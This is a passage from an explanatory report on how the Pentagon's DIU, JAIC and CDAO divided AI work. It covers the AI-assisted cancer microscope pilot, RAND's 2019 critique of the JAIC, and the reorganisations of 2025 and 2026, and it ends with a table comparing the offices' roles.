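The microscope applies the trained model to ordinary glass slides. A camera photographs the part of the slide under the lens, and an attached computer runs the model on the picture. The computer outlines any area where the probability of tumour is high enough, and a tiny display projects the outline into the eyepiece, over the tissue. When the pathologist moves the slide, the computer repeats the process quickly enough for the outline to keep up. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis.

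The alternative was to scan every slide and have pathologists work from a screen. Hospitals would need expensive scanners and computer systems, and most pathologists still preferred a microscope. Google's *An Augmented Reality Microscope for Cancer Detection* (2018) had presented the device as an addition to existing microscopes, made from low-cost parts. The device can also work without an internet connection, which matters on ships and at remote bases. Tetteh recalled that when he was a surgeon on an aircraft carrier, a biopsy might wait weeks or months for the ship to reach port.

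The Pentagon also had an unusually large collection of material for training AI. The Joint Pathology Center in Maryland holds 55 million slides from 7.4 million specimens. In 2020, most of the collection existed only on glass slides, and the Defense Health Agency was working to scan and label part of it. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events* (2025) included a session on how the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs were retrieving and storing old pathology material for machine learning.

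Google planned to install ten microscopes with models it already had for prostate cancer and for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, so the first microscopes did not depend on the archive. According to *Artificial Intelligence Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection*, Google developed the lymph-node model on 270 slides from a public collection and tested it on another 129. Google then planned to train two new models on military images, after removing the patients' identities, and to show the Pentagon how to train more without Google's help. Brooke Army Medical Center in Texas received the first microscope in October 2020.

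### Test results and status

DIU's fullest account, *AI-Enabled Microscopes Demonstrate the Potential for More Timely and Accurate Cancer Detection* (September 2023), reports that the project had produced four new models. Ten military and veterans' hospitals had used the software in a study that gathered pathologists' opinions. Thirteen microscopes were in use for a second study, which exposed the models to more users and a wider mix of cases.

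DIU gave no accuracy figures from either study. It reported that pathologists with AI help were faster and more accurate at finding micrometastases, which are very small deposits of cancer that has spread. But DIU based its conclusions partly on "existing literature", and this one closely matches the result of an earlier experiment summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role*. Six pathologists reviewed 70 scanned lymph-node slides with and without an algorithm's help. They detected 91 per cent of micrometastases with help and 83 per cent without it. If the algorithm had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. They also worked faster with help and found the slides easier to judge. Because they used scanned images, the experiment could not show how well the microscope would work in a busy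 hospital laboratory.

DIU also reported an "AUC of 99%" for the model. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks cases. An AUC of 99 per cent means that, given one random slide with cancer and one without, the model will score the cancerous slide higher 99 times out of 100. The share of its diagnoses that would be right could differ from 99 per cent, because it depends on the threshold for drawing an outline and on how common cancer is among the patients. DIU did not say which slides the figure came from, and a model that does well on one laboratory's slides may do worse on another's, where the stains and scanners differ.

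The microscope was still a research instrument in 2023. Engadget's *Google is developing an AI-powered microscope to help doctors spot cancer* reported that 13 prototypes existed and none had yet been used to diagnose a patient. Google Public Sector, Google's government business, describes the microscope as "deployed at military treatment facilities around the world", which is true of the test units but could be taken to mean that it is used in routine care. Each microscope cost $90,000 to $100,000, according to *Sharper Vision for Cancer*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

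DIU had hoped to offer the microscope to government buyers through the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, by the summer of 2023, but it was still working on this in September. A listing there would have counted as a transition, but DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report* did not include the microscope among the transitions it described. By then, the CDAO had replaced the JAIC as a partner. The second hospital study is the project's latest known stage, and no purchase for routine use is known.

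### Three projects without a known link to the JAIC

Two other DIU pilots led to follow-on contracts in April 2020, each with another Pentagon agency. Project VOLTRON tested software that searches other software for security flaws. Brown told the Senate in 2019 that it had already found unknown flaws in aircraft systems then in service. ForAllSecure's prototype cost $6.3 million and led to a production agreement worth up to $45 million with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities. The JAIC had its own cyber project in 2019, but it focused on monitoring networks and their users.

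The other pilot, Rapid Analysis of Threat Exposure (RATE), used commercial watches and rings to warn of infection up to 48 hours before symptoms. Philips had trained the algorithm on records of hospital infections. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, DIU adapted the project and expanded it from 400 participants to more than 7,000 in six months. With data from more than 250 COVID-19 cases, the algorithm reached a precision of just over 65 per cent, so about one alert in three was false. DIU did not report how many infections it missed. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on protection against biological and other weapons, took over the project under a standard contract. HIT Consultant reported that the Pentagon later gave Philips $25 million to develop it over four years.

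DIU's 2020 report does not mention the JAIC in connection with either pilot, though it names the JAIC as a partner in Predictive Health and in a project to automate accounting.

Much less is known about the strategic planning tool. Brown described it in 2019 as a prototype that would use AI to reason about "high-level strategic questions", estimate how one event might lead to another, and suggest alternative strategies. He did not name the company or the customer. The tool is not among the AI projects in DIU's 2020 report, and its only known link to the JAIC is Brown's general plan to pass successful AI prototypes there.

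## How have AI roles been divided since the JAIC's early years?

In December 2018, the JAIC's director, General Shanahan, asked the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the Pentagon's position in AI, which Congress had told the department to study. The resulting report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), was the first detailed study of the JAIC's weaknesses. It concluded that the Pentagon had failed to give the JAIC visibility, authority and committed resources, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed in its assigned mandate".

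### RAND's findings

RAND drew on 68 interviews in government and 34 in companies and universities. Interviewees were often unsure what the JAIC was for or how its work related to that of the military services. Some thought it should collect good practices, some that it should build a few shared tools, and some that it should report directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. RAND did not think better publicity would help, because the Pentagon had not decided what it wanted the JAIC to be.

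The JAIC was supposed to coordinate the larger AI initiatives, but it could not redirect their money or stop one that conflicted with the department's strategy. At most it could keep a list of them, and even that was difficult. RAND found no clear rule for deciding what counted as an AI initiative.

Companies told RAND that spreading AI through a large organisation took a five-year plan, a precise goal and funding that grew over several years. The JAIC had no such plan, and RAND considered its mission too vague to base one on. RAND could not establish whether the JAIC could submit its own request in the Pentagon's multi-year budget process, and offered no view on whether the JAIC's current budget was large enough.

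The JAIC commissioned the RAND study and had an interest in hearing that it needed more power. But RAND also told the JAIC to write a five-year plan with measures of progress, and its findings on coordination matched what General Shanahan had told the Senate.

### A JAIC that could buy for itself

RAND advised the Pentagon to match the JAIC's authority and resources to its mission. Congress did part of this in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act moved the JAIC's reporting line from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary of defense. It also let the JAIC's director buy in the centre's own name, up to $75 million a year in new contracts. It did not give the JAIC control over what the military services spent.

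The JAIC had relied on DIU to award the contracts for Predictive Health. With its own purchasing authority, it could run such a competition itself and keep any follow-on contract. At DIU's average of about $3 million per prototype, the JAIC's annual allowance of $75 million would pay for some 25 prototypes, about half of what DIU had been awarding each year, although a single large production order could use up the allowance.

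DIU still had more experience with start-ups, and companies that had never sold to the military were more likely to have heard of it than of the JAIC. But in 2021 the JAIC set up its own channel to AI companies, called Tradewind. The JAIC also had less use for finished pilots, because Lieutenant General Michael Groen, its director from October 2020, wanted it to build fewer products and spend more of its effort helping other parts of the department build theirs.

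### The creation of the CDAO

The JAIC had little time to use its new powers. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which began work in February 2022 and was fully operating by June. It absorbed the JAIC, the office of the chief data officer, the department's main data-analysis platform, Advana, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. Hicks made the new office responsible for the department's data and AI strategy and policy, shared digital infrastructure, and helping to spread successful tools.

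The JAIC had struggled with poor helicopter records while a different office set the department's data policy. One practical argument for the merger was that a single head could now deal with both.

The CDAO kept the JAIC's work on policy and shared infrastructure, and it turned Tradewind into a marketplace, Tradewinds, where military buyers can choose products. Adoption fell mainly to the services. The National Mission Initiatives seem to have ended as a way of organising the work, though what happened to each is harder to trace.

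RAND had expected a central AI office to become unnecessary once AI had spread through the department, but thought this would take ten years or more. The JAIC closed in a reorganisation after less than four years. GAO's findings on predictive maintenance that year showed that AI had not yet fully spread through the department.

### DIU takes on scaling

Meanwhile, DIU's total number of prototype awards, across all fields of technology, more than doubled from the end of 2020 to reach 450 by the end of fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). DIU also moved into AI policy. Its Responsible AI Guidelines, published in November 2021, turned the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into questions that companies and officials must answer while planning, building and using a system. The CDAO later made the guidelines a core part of its own toolkit.

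In April 2023, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin took DIU out of the research and engineering office and had its director report directly to him. He named Doug Beck, an Apple executive, as director. That December, Congress wrote the direct reporting line into law.

Beck's plan, announced in August 2023, was called DIU 3.0. By DIU's account, its first phase had built contacts with technology companies, and its second, from 2016, had used prototypes to show that commercial products could solve military problems. DIU acknowledged that the second phase had limited effect, partly because the Pentagon was bad at buying new technology in quantity and DIU was not well placed to change that. Under DIU 3.0, it would focus on the military's most serious needs and try to get products into wide use. It sent staff to the combatant commands, which run operations, and helped lead Replicator, an effort to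 deliver large numbers of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years.

In 2019 Brown had expected the JAIC to do the scaling, but DIU was now taking on part of that job, for all kinds of technology.

GAO found that DIU had no good way of telling whether its new plan, DIU 3.0, was working, because it had set no performance goals or measures and had not decided what information to collect. DIU officials intended to set goals but gave no date. DIU could report that 51 per cent of completed prototypes had gone into production, but a product bought for one base counts the same in that figure as one bought for a whole service. GAO made six recommendations, including that DIU set goals and measures and use the results in its decisions, and DIU agreed with them. RAND had made much the same criticism of the Pentagon's AI strategy in 2019.

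### How DIU and the CDAO shared the work

In January 2025, Beck and Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, set out their division of labour in *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025). They wrote that DIU brought in commercial products and ran prototypes for specific military needs, while the CDAO provided data, computing power, software and rules that any AI project could use. DIU's companies were meant to build on the CDAO's infrastructure from the start. Successful products would then spread through Tradewinds or through contracts run by the services, which they called the department's "true 'engines of scale'".

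Their main example was a project with the Navy on underwater drones that hunt for mines, using AI to recognise them in images. The drones gave more false alarms when the Navy moved them to a new area. The seabed there differs from the one in the training images, so the model may mistake harmless objects for mines, a common problem called distribution shift. Fixing it requires adding images from the new area, retraining and retesting the model, and sending the update to the drones. A software company can do this quickly, but the Navy had to fly hard drives between separate secure networks, and an update took six months.

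DIU, the CDAO and the Navy used DIU's Commercial Solutions Opening to find companies whose tools already managed such updates in industry. After DIU and the Navy deployed the tools in an exercise, an update took a few days. The two offices were then extending the tools to other equipment through the CDAO's infrastructure. Beck and Plumb were describing their own project and did not report how far false alarms fell, so the result is evidence of faster updates but not necessarily of better detection. The CDAO joined the project well before there was a finished product to hand over, as the JAIC had in Predictive Health.

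The CDAO and DIU were also setting up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for the most advanced AI. The CDAO would house the cell, DIU would supply its leaders, and the heads of both offices would chair its board.

### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

This arrangement between two independent offices did not last the year. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, a move the CDAO (2025) said would speed up the use of AI. Beck resigned later that month (Albon, 2025). Michael also took control of DIU in August, according to Breaking Defense, so work could now pass between the two offices within a single chain of command.

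Some analysts feared that the CDAO would lose influence because it no longer reported to the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office work faster. The CDAO's timeline lists one large product after the change, a site called GenAI.mil that offers generative AI tools to all of the department's military, civilian and contract employees. But the site's launch doesn't show whether the new reporting line helped.

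Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the structure more formal on 9 January 2026 with a memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). President Trump had given the Defense Department that name by executive order in 2025. The memo made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, in charge of six organisations including DIU, the CDAO and DARPA. DIU was to be the main point of contact for commercial companies and to help military buyers adopt their products. The CDAO was to supply AI and data infrastructure to everyone else. Brown, by then DIU's former director, welcomed the change in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, saying that the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing".

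DIU also became a Field Activity, a type of agency that provides a service to several parts of the military. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced the new status and a new director, former assistant secretary Owen West, on 14 January. The status gave the director more control over budget and staff, but it raised a legal question because DIU's director must by law report to the Secretary "without intervening authority", while a Field Activity must have a supervisor below the Secretary. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 10 U.S.C. § 191 and Section 8044* (2026) that the Secretary and a lower-ranking supervisor could both supervise DIU at once. Michael therefore oversees DIU, but its director can still go directly to Hegseth.

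In July West replaced DIU's seven technology portfolios, one of which was AI, with three. *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026) lists them as unmanned systems, "kill webs" that involve networks and sensors, and "10x" technologies. AI became part of all DIU's work, according to Sun Media's *美國防創新部門轉型聚焦無人作戰 擬降低「單位殺傷成本」* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. A maintenance tool like C3's would fit less obviously into this structure than into the old AI portfolio.

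West led DIU only briefly. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 October that West had left to run the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes and help set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. His deputy Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor who had led a billion-dollar drone programme, became acting director. West was still in his new job on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) called him chief executive of Project Agincourt, the effort to create the command.

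The CDAO changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Its programmes and contracts continue, and the new name does not mean it has a new kind of technology. Cameron Stanley leads the office, with Mapes as principal deputy. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) lists its main programmes as the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The military uses it for intelligence and for command and control.

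It has become harder to find out who runs these programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only Stanley and Mapes, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven.

Both offices have promised to measure their work better. In January Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days to define measures of how quickly it deployed AI in its leading projects, with monthly reports to follow, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. West planned to publish scorecards for DIU and share them with Congress, Sun Media reported. The scorecards would track DIU's spending through to deployment and cover measures such as contracting speed and cost reductions. These plans partly meet GAO's request, but deployment speed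 doesn't show whether a tool works well or is widely used.

The table compares the three offices, taking the JAIC as it was between 2018 and 2022.

| Task | DIU | JAIC | CDAO (now SIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vendors | Runs open competitions for commercial products | Relied on other offices' contracts, including DIU's; had its own channel from 2021 | Runs the Tradewinds marketplace; also uses DIU's competitions |
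| Testing | Runs prototypes with military users | Developed and tried its own tools with the services | Sets standards; planned joint work with DIU on advanced AI |
| Paying | Relied mostly on military partners' money up to 2020 | Funded its own projects and some joint ones; could sign new contracts from 2021, up to $75 million a year | Funds shared infrastructure and software licences |
| Scaling | Helps services buy proven products; a central aim since 2023 | Had the task of spreading pilots, but no control over service budgets | Offers shared tools; the services decide what to adopt |
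| Shared infrastructure | Has its companies build on the CDAO's | Began a "common foundation" of data and tools | Provides data platforms, computing and GenAI.mil |
| Policy | Wrote the Responsible AI Guidelines | Coordinated AI policy and ethics | Sets AI standards and guidelines for the department |
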